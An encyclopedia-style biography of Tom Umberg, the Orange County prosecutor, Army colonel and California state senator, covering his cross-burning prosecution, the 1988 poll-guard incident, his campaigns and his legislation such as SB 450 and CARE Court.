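# Tom Umberg: prosecutor, Army officer and California Senate Judiciary chair

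## Military service, federal prosecutions and the Clinton drug policy office

Thomas John Umberg (born September 25, 1955) is an American lawyer, retired Army colonel and Democratic politician from Orange County, California. He has been a federal prosecutor, a deputy director of the White House drug policy office under President Bill Clinton, a three-term member of the California State Assembly and a two-term state senator. From 2021 he chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, which reviews bills on legal matters such as courts and civil liability and heard many of California's bills on artificial intelligence. His Senate service ends in December 2026. In November 2026 voters elected him to the State Board of Equalization, which oversees property tax administration in California.

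| Years | Position |
|---|---|
| 1977–2010 | U.S. Army, first on active duty and later in the reserve |
| 1987–1990 | Assistant U.S. Attorney, Orange County |
| 1990–1994 | State Assembly, first two terms |
| 1994 | Democratic candidate for state attorney general (lost) |
| 1996 | Head of Clinton's reelection campaign in California |
| 1997–2000 | Deputy Director for Supply Reduction, Office of National Drug Control Policy |
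| 2002, 2006, 2007 | Lost campaigns for insurance commissioner, State Senate and county supervisor |
| August–December 2004 | Recalled to active duty as a prosecutor in the Guantanamo Bay cases |
| 2004–2006 | State Assembly, third term |
| 2009–2010 | Recalled to active duty as anti-corruption chief in Afghanistan |
| 2018–2026 | State Senate |
| 2021–2026 | Chair, Senate Judiciary Committee |
| From January 4, 2027 | State Board of Equalization |

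California's State Legislature consists of an Assembly of 80 members who serve two-year terms and a Senate of 40 members who serve four-year terms. A bill goes through one or more committees and then a floor vote in the house where it starts, and repeats those steps in the other house before it reaches the governor. A committee can therefore stop a bill before most legislators vote on it. Umberg entered the Legislature from Orange County, which Republicans had dominated for decades. His Assembly district in Santa Ana and Garden Grove was mostly Democratic, but the Los Angeles Times reported in 1993 that it had a reputation for electing Republicans. Its voters had helped send the conservatives Robert Dornan to Congress and Rob Hurtt to the State Senate. Umberg told the paper then that he did not expect Orange County ever to be without a Democrat in elective office again.

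### The Army

Umberg joined the military to pay for college. In *A life within the rule of law*, an essay for the legal newspaper Daily Journal, Umberg (2024) wrote that he had no interest in the Army at 17, but that a scholarship from the Reserve Officers' Training Corps (ROTC), which trains college students as officers, was his way out of a small Illinois town. The scholarship required four years of active duty. He graduated from the University of California, Los Angeles in 1977 and earned his law degree in 1980 from what was then the University of California's Hastings College of the Law, in San Francisco.

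He served in South Korea with the 2nd Infantry Division and in Italy, attached to NATO forces. He was also a paratrooper, for a time with the Army's Special Operations Command. As an officer of the Judge Advocate General's (JAG) Corps, the Army's legal branch, he tried more than 50 felony cases in Korea, Italy and the United States, according to JoinCalifornia's *Tom Umberg*, an entry in an online archive of California elections. Best Lawyers' *Thomas J. Umberg*, an entry in a lawyer directory, has the same figure in the same words, so both probably come from a biography that Umberg or his firm supplied.

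Umberg wrote in the essay that the Army he joined was "broken", with low morale and many soldiers in trouble. He admired one of its remedies, a Retraining Brigade for soldiers convicted by court-martial. They went through three months of discipline, physical training and refresher courses and then returned to duty, instead of sitting in the stockade and leaving with a bad discharge. By his account, the great majority finished their enlistments, and he later applied the idea in a bill on drug, veterans' and mental health courts.

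After active duty he stayed in the Army Reserve, and by December 1990 he was a major. That month, his annual reserve duty conflicted with his swearing-in for his first term in the Assembly. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Umberg, an Officer and Assemblyman, Double-Times It* that he was under orders to be in Charlottesville, Virginia, at 7:30 that morning. He persuaded the reserve to let him start a day late. The same week, as American forces gathered for the Persian Gulf War, the Army put his wife Robin, an intensive care nurse and also a major in the reserve, on alert for up to six months of active duty.

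Umberg did not go to the Gulf. His unit spent part of 1990 at Fort Irwin, in the California desert, and one of his 1992 campaign mailers reproduced postcards he had written home from there, with the line "I'm in the desert with the Army." Nearly a dozen retired officers accused him of leading voters to think he had served in Saudi Arabia, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Retired Officers Accuse Umberg of Duping Voters* (1992). One of the officers sat on the county Republican committee, and some of the others supported Umberg's opponent, as her manager conceded. Umberg answered that the cards plainly came from Fort Irwin, and his aides pointed to the San Bernardino County postmark. If so, the mailer contained nothing false, though a voter who skimmed it so soon after the war could easily have thought he had served in the Gulf.

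The Army recalled Umberg in August 2004, during his campaign to return to the Assembly, and kept him until December. JoinCalifornia describes his job as war crimes prosecutor at Guantanamo Bay, the American naval base in Cuba where the military held prisoners from the war on terrorism. The Pentagon was then opening its first military commissions there, which were trials before panels of officers, outside the civilian courts. The Pew Charitable Trusts reported in *Some Lawmakers Take Unusual Path to Power* (2004) that Umberg was helping with terrorism cases and was at Guantanamo on election night, while his wife gave the acceptance speech beside a life-size cutout of him.

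In June 2005 the Orange County Register published an investigation of those months. According to the alternative newspaper OC Weekly, the Register's main finding was that Umberg had been in Cuba twice, for a total of 16 days, during the last four months of the campaign, and had spent most of his time in the Washington area preparing legal briefs. OC Weekly concluded that he had lied about his service. The findings do not fully support that conclusion, because drafting briefs is ordinary work for a prosecutor, active duty in Washington would also have kept him away from Orange County, and one of the two trips may have covered election night. But his campaign had said he could not attend a single election event because he was posted at Guantanamo, and voters who inferred that he was spending the autumn at the prison camp were wrong.

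Umberg received a Bronze Star for his last deployment, to Afghanistan in 2009–10. The armed forces give the medal for heroism or for meritorious service in a combat zone, and his was for meritorious service, according to his campaign. The campaign says he led the American military's effort against corruption in the Afghan army and police. In the Daily Journal profile *Thomas J Umberg* (2024), he likewise called himself the officer in charge of that effort.

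In the essay, Umberg described an Afghan sergeant who signed a statement accusing his commander of taking the soldiers' food and selling ammunition to the Taliban. The sergeant knew he was risking his life, Umberg wrote, and two days later he went missing. Such investigations depend on soldiers who will give evidence against their superiors, and a disappearance like this would discourage other witnesses. Neither the essay nor the campaign's account gives the number of commanders removed or convicted, so the results of Umberg's work are less well documented than his medal and title. He left the Army as a colonel in 2010. The following year he became co-chair of a State Department partnership with private lawyers for justice reform in Afghanistan.

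### Federal prosecutor in Orange County

Umberg became an Assistant U.S. Attorney, a federal prosecutor, in 1987, seven years after he earned his law degree, though some biographies go straight from the degree to the appointment. The White House release *President Clinton Names Thomas J. Umberg as Deputy Director for Supply Reduction* (1997) dates his service in the Central District of California, which includes Orange County, from 1987 to 1990. JoinCalifornia gives the same years, and court reports from 1988 and 1989 show him working in the federal courthouse in Santa Ana.

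Those reports cover one case in detail. On July 28, 1988, Alvin Heisser and his family woke to find a four-foot wooden cross burning in front of their home in Westminster. They were one of three black families in the neighborhood, and Heisser had led the county chapter of the NAACP in the 1960s. In October a federal grand jury indicted Gary Skillman, who lived a block away. According to the indictment, Skillman and another person built the cross at Skillman's home, wrapped it in cloth, carried it to the Heissers' yard, poured flammable liquid on it and lit it.

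California had no cross-burning law at the time, and prosecutors usually had to take such cases to federal court under what the Los Angeles Times, in *A Special Report*, called "obscure property rights laws". In the later appeal, Circuit Judge Hug described the first count as a conspiracy to intimidate the Heissers, on account of race, in their right to hold and occupy a dwelling. The second count was the intimidation itself, and the third was the use of fire to commit a felony. The Los Angeles Times article *Suspect Denies He Terrorized Family With Cross Burning* put the maximum penalty for all three at 21 years in prison and $600,000 in fines.

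Umberg asked the magistrate to hold Skillman without bail as a flight risk, because Skillman, who was on probation for drug possession, had failed to report for weekend jail time on the two previous weekends. The magistrate found no "clear and convincing" evidence of danger to the community and set bail at $50,000. Skillman was still in custody when the trial opened two months later.

Some of the evidence came from Skillman himself, who had twice told Westminster police that the cross was made in his garage from his own materials and had led them to a container that allegedly held the flammable liquid. He also said he had helped take the cross to the house, but he denied taking part in the burning. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Trial Under Way in Westminster Cross-Burning* (1988) that an acquaintance was ready to testify that Skillman had announced the plan beforehand and boasted of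 it afterwards. The acquaintance was the stepfather of a woman Skillman had dated. Other witnesses described Skillman's racist talk, his swastikas and his tattoos.

Skillman's public defender, Dean Steward, called him a bystander and said the mastermind was a friend, whom prosecutors had not charged and neither side could find. Steward's main complaint was that the government had proved what Skillman believed but had no proof that he acted on it. He noted that Umberg had used a racial slur eight times in his closing remarks, and said the case was so emotional that the jury would convict a ham sandwich. Umberg told the jurors that Skillman could "hate as much as he wants to hate", but that society had a right to protect itself once he turned that hatred into an act of terrorism.

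The charges required proof that the Heissers' race was the motive, so Skillman's views were relevant, though Steward had a point about the volume of racist material. Skillman's own statements to the police tied him to making and carrying the cross. The jury convicted him on all counts in January 1989. The trial lasted a little over six hours and the jury deliberated for 15 minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Man Convicted of Burning a Cross at Home of Blacks*. The jurors' first vote was not unanimous.

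Judge J. Spencer Letts sentenced Skillman to 37 months, far below the 21 years in the statutes but the most that federal sentencing guidelines allowed, according to the Los Angeles Times article *37-Month Term Given Man for Cross Burning*. Umberg had asked for the maximum because he thought a tough sentence would send a message to other white supremacists, according to the paper's editorial *A Blow Against Bigotry*. Skillman appealed to the federal Ninth Circuit. When Umberg, by then an assemblyman, carried the law that made cross burning a state crime with a three-year penalty, the Los Angeles Times still described the case as a conviction he had won.

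Much less is on record about his fraud cases. His Best Lawyers profile names two: "Uranium for Tax Dollars", which it groups with tax evasion schemes, and "Marco Numismatics", which it calls a nationwide fraud on seniors. Numismatics is coin collecting, and Orange County was a center of telephone coin fraud. An investigator told the Los Angeles Times for *Telephone Pitches Tar Reputations of Coin Dealers* that sellers in "boiler rooms", offices full of high-pressure callers, took in an average of about $1 million a month per operation. At least 10 of the 150 telemarketing operations that a state task force was watching dealt heavily in coins, and most of those were in Orange County. The profile omits the defendants, charges and verdicts in the Marco case, so it shows only the kind of work Umberg did.

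The same gap affects the best-known claim about Tom Umberg's years as a prosecutor, his campaign's statement that he had a "100% conviction rate". The campaign also says he tried over 100 cases "to verdict or judgment", but that total includes workplace harassment, normally a civil matter, so it seems to mix his prosecutions with other work. Newspaper reports of the Skillman trial independently confirm one conviction. Checking the rate would require a list of every case he filed, including acquittals and dismissals, which the campaign does not supply. The claim may still be true, since federal prosecutors win the great majority of their cases and Umberg held the job for only about three years. He left in 1990 to run for the Assembly, citing an incident on Election Day 1988, when guards stood at polling places in Santa Ana.

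### The White House drug policy office

In April 1996, more than a year after Umberg left office, Clinton's campaign chose him to run its effort in California, the state with the most electoral votes (54). He worked with Bill Carrick, the consultant behind Dianne Feinstein's two victories in U.S. Senate races. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Umberg to Head State Clinton Campaign* that the choice had taken months, partly because ethics laws kept most administration officials from taking campaign jobs. Those laws did not prevent Umberg, a former assemblyman in private practice, from taking the job. Clinton carried the state in November.

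In August 1997 Clinton announced that he would nominate Umberg as Deputy Director for Supply Reduction in the Office of National Drug Control Policy, which coordinates federal drug policy from within the White House. The U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing for Umberg and another nominee to the office on November 6, 1997, and published the record as *Nominations of Robert S. Warshaw, to be Associate Director* (1998). The Senate confirmed Umberg, who served until 2000 under Barry McCaffrey, a retired Army general whom the press called the drug czar.

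Umberg's own biographies usually call him the "deputy drug czar", which slightly overstates his position. The staff list in vLex's *Office of National Drug Control Policy* shows Donald Vereen as McCaffrey's deputy director and places Umberg further down, as head of one of the office's branches, next to an acting deputy director for demand reduction.

One of the two branches handled demand reduction, which aims to lower the number of people who want drugs through prevention and treatment. The other handled supply reduction, which means keeping drugs from reaching people by seizing shipments on the way to the United States, gathering intelligence on traffickers, and helping other governments act against growers and smugglers. If this works, drugs become scarcer and more expensive, and people use less of them.

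Umberg's office did not command the ships, agents or soldiers involved. A deputy director's job was to get the federal departments that did, along with foreign governments, to follow one plan. According to a 2001 report by International Information Programs, a State Department information service, that year's budget requested money for supply reduction in the departments of State, Justice, Treasury, Defense and Transportation, which then included the Coast Guard. The money was for aid to Colombia and its neighbors, security on the southwestern border and operations against drug sources inside the United States.

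Umberg worked with Mexican officials on drug control as a senior member of the High Level Contact Group, a forum of the U.S. and Mexican governments. According to Best Lawyers, he also led American delegations to Mexico, Colombia, Venezuela and Brazil, and signed a counter-drug cooperation agreement for the Western Hemisphere in Montevideo on behalf of the United States. The Army had also sent him to Colombia, where he learned what traffickers could do to officials who cooperated. In his essay, he writes that traffickers there kidnapped and killed the son of a provincial police commander who had refused a large bribe to ignore the drug trade.

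Critics of supply reduction argue that it does not reduce supply. The Transnational Institute's *International Counternarcotics Policies* used United Nations figures to assess the policy over a decade of American aid to the Andean countries. The region produced 925 tons of cocaine in 1999 and between 842 and 1,111 tons in 2009. If the aid had made cocaine scarce, its price should have risen, but a gram cost $224 on American streets in 2000 and $216 in 2008, after adjustment for purity and inflation.

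Umberg had left before most of that decade, so the figures are better evidence about the strategy he helped coordinate than about his own three years. Defenders can also argue that production might have grown without the aid, and a comparison of two years cannot rule that out. The price is harder for them to explain, because the policy was meant to reduce drug use by raising prices. Umberg returned to drug policy as a state senator, with bills on fentanyl.

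### Law practice

Between public posts, Umberg worked as a trial lawyer. He joined Morrison & Foerster, a large California firm, as a partner in 1995, left for the White House, and later ran the firm's Orange County office from 2003 to 2005. After a partnership at another large firm, Manatt, Phelps & Phillips, he co-founded Umberg Zipser, a small firm in Irvine, where he remained a partner while serving in the Senate. Best Lawyers has listed him since 2008 and recognizes him for commercial and real estate litigation. His profile there also lists white-collar criminal defense.

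## Assembly terms and lost campaigns, 1990–2012

### The poll guards of 1988

On November 8, 1988, uniformed guards stood at 20 polling places in heavily Latino precincts of Santa Ana. Some held signs in English and Spanish warning that non-citizens could not vote. Voters in the 72nd Assembly District were choosing a president and a successor to a Republican assemblyman who had died. Curt Pringle was the Republican candidate for the seat and Rick Thierbach was the Democrat.

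Umberg was the federal prosecutor on duty for Election Day. After reports that police officers were keeping Latinos from voting, he and another lawyer went to one of the polling places and found a woman in police-style clothing with one of the signs. By his account, she spoke with a Latino couple who had come to vote, and they walked away. The columnist Gustavo Arellano told the radio host Steve Chiotakis in *What happened when poll guards showed up in heavily Latino OC districts* (2020) that Umberg had watched from a distance as voters saw the guards and turned back. In 2026, while promoting a bill on polling places, Umberg said that the "rent-a-cops" had dissuaded people from voting, according to The Sacramento Bee's *California Democrats propose election laws to keep ICE away from polling places*.

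The county Republican Party had hired the guards for $4,000. Its chairman, Thomas Fuentes, accepted responsibility, the Los Angeles Times reported in *GOP Official Says He OKd Observers at Polls*. He said Pringle's consultant, Carlos Rodriguez, had asked for the guards because the two men feared Democrats would bring illegally registered people to the polls. The state party's guidelines ruled out uniformed personnel at polling places, and its chairman, Bob Naylor, told the Los Angeles Times (1988) that the guards were a "terrible symbolic insult to the Hispanic community". The county registrar of voters ordered the guards away. The party said they had all left by midday, but one voter, Rumaldo Madrid, said a guard confronted him at 5 or 6 p.m., the paper reported in *Poll Guard Dispute Heats Up Again* (1988).

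Pringle won by 867 votes. Arellano told Chiotakis that "of course it worked", which is possible but hard to establish. To change the result, the guards would have had to turn away an average of more than 43 Thierbach voters at each of the 20 polling places, and according to the party, they had only the morning to do it.

Six Latino voters sued Pringle, the county party and several officials and consultants in federal court, accusing them of conspiring to violate voting rights. Their lawyer, Joseph Remcho, obtained documents that he called a "sure-fire winner", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Voters to Get $400,000 in O.C. Poll-Guard Suit* (1989). A Republican strategist had written "Carlos" and "goons" on his calendar, along with the names of security companies. Two days later he sent Rodriguez a memo with the words "voters will be challenged". A map for a sign company showed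 "Thank You Curt Pringle" signs in mostly white areas and "Non Citizens Can't Vote" signs in Latino ones. The party's lawyer answered that the "goons" were Democrats allegedly registering voters illegally, and that the guards' final instructions were not to challenge anyone.

The two sides settled in December 1989, three weeks before trial. The defendants' insurers paid $400,000, and earlier payments from the registrar and the security firm brought the total to $480,000. About half went to legal costs. The five remaining plaintiffs kept $17,000 each and together gave $150,000 to voter registration and education groups. The defendants admitted no wrongdoing, and their lawyers said the insurers had insisted on settling for economic reasons.

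Madrid, the sixth plaintiff, was the only one who said that guards had dissuaded him from voting. He left the suit because he was not sure that they were the Republicans' guards, and the party then cited his departure to support its position that it had kept nobody from voting. The couple Umberg saw would count against that position, unless they came back later. Another plaintiff, Santa Ana police officer Jose Vargas, went home when he heard about the guards, but got angry and returned to vote.

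A claim against the state Republican Party remained after the settlement. Judge Letts, who had sentenced Skillman in the cross-burning case, dismissed it in December 1989, reasoning that the state party had learned of the guards only afterwards. A Ninth Circuit panel reversed him on July 25, 1991, in *Hispanic Political Council v. Pringle*. A lawyer named William Godfrey ran the state party's ballot-security program in the county. According to disputed evidence, when the registrar asked him to remove the guards, he told them to change into civilian clothes and go back. The panel thought this was enough to let the claim proceed, but stressed that nobody had yet proved a conspiracy.

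No criminal charges followed. The Justice Department closed its case in February 1991, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Won't Prosecute in GOP Poll Guard Case* (1991). Federal investigators had written the previous fall that federal law did not apply because the incident concerned a state race. That reasoning is a little puzzling, since the voters who met the guards had also come to vote for president. The state had already responded in 1989, when Governor George Deukmejian, a Republican, signed a bill by State Senator Milton Marks that banned uniformed guards within 100 feet of a polling place.

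### Beating Pringle, and the first two terms

Umberg has said he ran against Pringle in 1990 because he was angry about the guards. He first won a divisive primary with 65 percent of the vote against Jerry Yudelson, an activist who had been active on the issue too. Yudelson had persuaded a San Diego congressman to call for a hearing on the guards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Primary Battle Proves Divisive for Democrats*.

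In November he beat Pringle by 25,247 votes to 23,411. The guards were a major issue, and Pringle and Fuentes later complained that the long investigation had damaged their campaigns. But Pringle was also a first-term member in a marginal seat, and fewer people voted than in the presidential year. Umberg received about 7,700 fewer votes than Thierbach had when losing that year, and Pringle's total fell by about 10,400. Pringle went back to his drapery business, then returned to the Assembly and became its last Republican Speaker.

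Umberg's first task in Sacramento was a special session on Deukmejian's plan to immediately cut $1 billion from the state budget. He expected to miss much of it because of his Army Reserve duty, but told the Los Angeles Times that he would fly back from Virginia if he was needed for an important vote. Two years later he won reelection with 60 percent of the vote against Republican Jo Ellen Allen, who benefited from the dispute over his desert postcards.

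Umberg became chairman of the Assembly's committee on environmental safety and toxic materials. After a train spilled pesticide into the upper Sacramento River near Dunsmuir in 1991, Attorney General Dan Lungren negotiated a $40 million settlement. Umberg said it was too small, while Lungren said it was fair and had sped up restoration.

Umberg was more conservative on crime than many Democrats. He sat on the Public Safety Committee, where the Democratic majority regularly killed Republican crime bills, and consistently voted for law-and-order measures, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Decision '94 / Special Guide to California's Elections* (1994). Besides the cross-burning law, he carried legislation on gun safety, particularly in homes with children. He also wrote a narrower version of the "three strikes" law. Under the version California adopted in 1994, a person with two serious or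 violent felonies on record faced 25 years to life for any third felony. Umberg's bill covered only the most violent criminals and would have sent fewer people to prison for life. He also supported the broader law, though he worried it would overcrowd the prisons.

### The 1994 race for attorney general

Umberg gave up his Assembly seat in 1994 to run against Lungren. He had enough support from powerful Democrats to deter Arlo Smith, the San Francisco district attorney who had nearly beaten Lungren in 1990, and he ran unopposed in the primary. The general election was harder, because no challenger in modern times had defeated a sitting attorney general. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Rising Stars of Their Parties Trade Charges Over Crime* (1994) that Lungren led by 15 points in its poll that fall and had more money for the final weeks.

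Crime dominated the campaign, but the candidates agreed on much of it. Both supported the death penalty, three strikes and the state's ban on assault weapons. Umberg wanted to ban more copycat versions of those weapons and focus more on juvenile crime, with a plan for a network of boot camps. He noted that the number of crimes had risen 2.1 percent since Lungren took office, and violent crimes 7.8 percent. Lungren replied that the rate per person had fallen. Both could be right, since a growing population can have more crimes but a lower rate.

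Umberg's harshest charge was that Lungren had "sold his office to the highest bidder". His main example was a case about lead in the foil on wine bottles. Lungren's deputies recommended settling with the wine industry for $3 million, but he accepted $900,000. The industry had given him more than $68,000 since 1990. Lungren said he cared more about getting lead out of the foil than about the money, and the vintners did agree to stop using lead. Donations followed by a lenient settlement are a fair reason for suspicion, but Lungren openly favored being less strict with business, so he might have settled on the same terms without them.

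In late October Umberg broadcast a television ad about Polly Klaas, a 12-year-old who was kidnapped from a slumber party at her home in October 1993 and killed. Her grandfather, Joe Klaas, had offered Umberg his help. In the ad, Klaas laid flowers at a memorial, wearing a T-shirt that read "Remember Polly. Dump Lungren." He said Lungren had increased his own public relations budget instead of spending $123,000 on a criminal-tracking system. Lungren called the ad sleazy and "just plain wrong".

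The facts reported in The Seattle Times' *Bad Taste?* (1994) partly supported Umberg. Ninety minutes after Polly's abduction, two sheriff's deputies came across the suspect, Richard Allen Davis, whose car was stuck in a ditch 12 miles from her house. They checked him by computer and found a valid license and no warrants. A state database of violent offenders would have shown that he was a convicted kidnapper, but Lungren had cut its funding in 1992, when he had to save $16 million. Lungren said soon after the murder that the system "would have helped our officers".

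His adviser Ken Khachigian argued that the deputies had no grounds to make an inquiry, but they did make one. The better defense is that they had not heard about the kidnapping, so even with Davis's record in front of them, they might have helped his car out of the ditch and let him go. The ad therefore overstated the difference the database would have made. In its editorial *Umberg for State Attorney General*, the Los Angeles Times endorsed Umberg but called the ad a "vicious low blow" and told him to pull it.

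Lungren won by 53.9 percent to 39.5 percent. The 14-point margin was almost the same as in the earlier poll, which suggests that neither the ad nor the charges about donors moved many votes. Umberg had hoped to run well in Los Angeles and the Bay Area and to cut into the Republican lead in Orange County. He carried only San Francisco, Alameda and Santa Cruz counties, narrowly lost Los Angeles County, and lost Orange County, his home, by almost 216,000 votes. Republicans did well across the country that year, and Umberg agreed with Lungren on the death penalty and three strikes, which gave voters worried about crime little reason to switch.

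### A third Assembly term and the same-sex marriage vote

After the 1996 Clinton campaign and his years in the drug policy office, Umberg ran for insurance commissioner in 2002. He came second in the Democratic primary with 28.3 percent of the vote. John Garamendi, who had held the job in the 1990s, won with 38.6 percent.

In 2004 Umberg won the Democratic nomination for his old Assembly seat by 365 votes over Claudia Alvarez, in a race with heavy spending by outside groups. He won the general election that November with 61 percent of the vote while on active duty in the Guantanamo cases. During this term he chaired the Elections and Redistricting Committee.

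His best-known vote came on September 6, 2005, on AB 849, a bill by Mark Leno of San Francisco to open marriage to same-sex couples. It would have redefined marriage as a contract between "two persons" instead of a man and a woman, while leaving clergy free to refuse any wedding. A bill needs 41 votes in the Assembly, a majority of all 80 members, so an abstention has the same effect as a no. Umberg had abstained in June, when an earlier version fell four votes short. Leno then put its text into a marine research bill that was already in the Senate, which passed it and sent it back to the Assembly. Days before the second vote, Umberg said he was "being lobbied hard" and still had an open mind, according to the Los Angeles Times article *State Senate Votes to Let Gays Marry*.

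The bill passed by 41 to 35, with no Republican votes. According to *Legislature OKs Gay Marriage*, Umberg told the Assembly that friends had cajoled, harassed and threatened him over the issue. He said the constituency he cared about was his three children, who might one day look back at where he had stood. Simon Salinas of Salinas cast the 41st vote after the count had stayed at 40 for several seconds, though admirers have credited Umberg with that deciding vote. The bill had no votes to spare, so it would have failed if Umberg had abstained again.

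California became the first state whose legislature approved same-sex marriage without a court order, but Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger vetoed the bill. In 2000, 61 percent of voters had approved Proposition 22, which recognized only marriages between a man and a woman, and the Legislature cannot amend such a measure without another popular vote. Leno's supporters argued that Proposition 22 could be read as covering only marriages from outside California, because voters had placed it right after a section on those marriages. In his veto message, which the California Legislature's *Bill Analysis* (2006) reproduces, Schwarzenegger wrote that the bill was unnecessary if the ban was unconstitutional and ineffective if it was constitutional. That reasoning works only if Proposition 22 also covered weddings inside California. The California Supreme Court agreed in 2008 that it did, then struck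 the measure down as unconstitutional.

### Two defeats and the rail board

In 2006 Umberg ran for an open State Senate seat instead of another Assembly term. Lou Correa, a county supervisor who had held the Assembly seat before him, entered the Democratic primary in January. Local Democrats wanted Correa to stay out, while the state party urged him to run. Correa said he was running partly because of allegations about where Umberg lived. The state constitution requires legislators to live in their districts, so the dispute concerned Umberg's eligibility as well as his honesty. It came only months after the Register's investigation of his Guantanamo service.

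Umberg asked a judge to remove Correa from the ballot for filing too many nominating signatures, but lost in March. In May he accused Correa and Don Perata, the Senate's President pro Tempore, of an illegal alliance to channel money into Correa's campaign. Critics also attacked Umberg for his marriage vote. Correa won by 59.8 percent to 40.2 percent. The result does not show how much the residency dispute, Perata's help, and Correa's following in a district where he had won before each affected the outcome.

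Correa's move to the Senate left his seat on the county Board of Supervisors empty, and Umberg entered the February 2007 special election as the favorite. Nearly three-quarters of the supervisor district's voters also lived in the Senate district where he had just campaigned. He finished third with 21.4 percent, behind two Republicans, Janet Nguyen and Trung Nguyen, who each had 24.1 percent. He was 1,187 votes behind Trung Nguyen, according to JoinCalifornia, and Janet Nguyen won the seat by three votes after a recount and a court case. Both parties' votes were split, so a split field does not explain Umberg's loss by itself. Another Democrat, Mark Rosen, drew 2,181 votes, enough to have put Umberg first if all of them had gone to him, but seven Republicans also divided their party's vote.

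Umberg next held an unelected post, serving from 2008 to 2012 on the California High-Speed Rail Authority, the state agency responsible for a planned fast train line between San Francisco and Los Angeles. He had carried legislation on high-speed rail as an assemblyman. In November 2008 voters approved almost $10 billion in bonds for the project. Umberg was deployed to Afghanistan for part of his time on the board.

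## The Senate seat for Orange County, his laws and term limits

### Unseating Janet Nguyen

Janet Nguyen, the Republican who won the 2007 supervisor's race, had represented the 34th Senate District since 2014. Umberg challenged her in 2018. In California, candidates of all parties run in a single primary, and the top two advance to the November election. Nguyen won 58.3 percent of the vote in June, Umberg was a distant second with 26.3 percent, and two other Democrats split the rest.

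Almost twice as many people voted in November, but Nguyen again led clearly on election night. NBC Los Angeles put her lead at 7 points, or nearly 11,000 votes. JoinCalifornia puts it at 13,815 votes, with 57 percent for Nguyen. The figures probably come from different times that night, since the first implies about 157,000 ballots counted and the second about 99,000.

Nguyen's lead then shrank from 7,729 votes on November 12 to 2,964 on November 15 and 1,179 on November 17, according to JoinCalifornia. Umberg went ahead by 438 on November 19 and declared victory nine days later. Nguyen did not concede, and a partial recount she requested in Santa Ana did not change the outcome. Umberg won by 135,062 votes to 131,973. Nguyen finished two votes ahead in the Orange County part of the district, 118,125 to 118,123, according to results published by the California Secretary of State. Umberg's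 margin came from the part of the district in Los Angeles County, around Long Beach, which cast about one in nine of the votes.

Everyone had voted by November 6, so the lead changed only because of the order in which officials counted the ballots. *Why Do Election Results Change After Election Day?* (Li, Hyun and Alvarez, 2021) reconstructs that order for Orange County. Right after the polls closed, the county released results from 360,000 early mail ballots. Overnight it added 280,000 ballots from polling places. Officials counted another 320,000 mail ballots later because voters had returned them at the last minute, and they first had to be sorted and checked against voters' records. More than 100,000 provisional ballots came last. People cast these when their names are missing from the precinct's list, so officials must confirm that they are eligible and have not already voted. About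 40 percent of the county's votes were counted after election night, close to the statewide share that BuzzFeed News reported.

Li and colleagues found that in Orange County, young, non-white and first-time voters, and those registered with neither major party, were more likely to cast ballots that officials counted late. Precincts with more young and non-white voters moved further toward the Democrats as counting continued. By NBC's figures, Umberg had about 46.5 percent of the vote on election night and must have won roughly 56 percent of the ballots counted afterward. Young Kim and Mimi Walters, Republican candidates for Congress whose leads in the county also disappeared, alleged fraud. But Li and colleagues found that the shifts were consistent with the makeup of the precincts and the usual order of processing ballots.

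Umberg came from behind because of the order in which votes were counted, but that doesn't explain why he won. Mike Moodian, a political scientist, told Voice of OC (2018), a local news site, that Umberg benefited from his familiar name, the congressional campaigns around him and hostility to President Trump. The county's Republican chairman, Fred Whitaker, thought many Republicans had voted for Democrats because of health care and the federal tax bill. Democrats won every congressional district in the county that year, so much of the swing had little to do with Umberg. But he won by only 3,089 votes, so his familiar name could still have made the difference.

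Umberg's win added to the Democrats' two-thirds majority in the State Legislature, which lets them raise taxes and override vetoes without Republican votes (Voice of OC, 2018). In 2022 he won reelection against Republican Rhonda Shader with 58.8 percent of the vote.

### Motels as housing

Umberg's *Senator Umberg 2025 Legislative Package*, which goes back to 2022, and his *October Newsletter* (2026) together show 58 of his bills becoming law in five years, including two Assembly bills he carried jointly. Many make small changes to court procedure or consumer law. One bars streaming services from playing advertisements louder than the program.

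One of his most useful early bills was SB 450, which the City of Long Beach sponsored in 2019. Until then, cities that wanted to turn run-down motels into housing for homeless people had to comply with the California Environmental Quality Act, which requires public agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. Opponents can sue over the study, and even an unsuccessful lawsuit can delay a project. SB 450 exempted the conversion of motels and hotels into transitional housing, which is temporary, or supportive housing, which comes with services such as counseling.

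The argument for the exemption was that the buildings already existed, so changing their use would do little environmental harm. But neighbors lost one of their main legal tools against projects they disliked. The Senate passed the bill unanimously, and only two Assembly members opposed it.

The pandemic made the idea much more important in 2020. Governor Gavin Newsom started Project Homekey, which gave cities and counties money to buy hotels and motels for homeless people. Homekey used Umberg's exemption, but the program's budget legislation also contained its own, so many of the purchases could probably have gone ahead without SB 450. In 2023 Umberg made his temporary exemption permanent with SB 91, which, according to his office, also streamlined the application process for a gondola to Dodger Stadium.

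### CARE Court

In 2022 Newsom asked Umberg to carry SB 1338, which created the Community Assistance, Recovery, and Empowerment (CARE) Court. It was meant for people with untreated severe mental illness, often living on the street. Their families had few options besides calling the police or waiting until the person became dangerous enough for a hospital to hold them.

SB 1338 lets relatives, clinicians, emergency workers and some others petition a civil court on behalf of an adult with schizophrenia or a related psychotic disorder. If the judge finds that the person qualifies, the county first tries to reach a voluntary agreement on treatment. If that fails, the judge can order a plan that includes medication, therapy and help with housing. The plan lasts up to a year and can be extended for a second. The judge can fine a county that does not comply. The court cannot have anyone medicated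 by force under the plan, but if the person does not complete it, a later court can consider that when deciding on a conservatorship, which can lead to involuntary treatment.

Only one senator and two Assembly members voted against the bill. The strongest opposition came from groups outside the Legislature, such as Disability Rights California and Human Rights Watch. They argued that a court order is coercive even without forced medication, and that people recover better when they choose their treatment. They also expected the burden to fall heavily on Black Californians, whom doctors diagnose with schizophrenia at higher rates. They pointed out that the law didn't guarantee housing, though the lack of it was often the most urgent problem. Disability-rights lawyers asked the California Supreme Court to block the law in 2023, but it declined to take the case.

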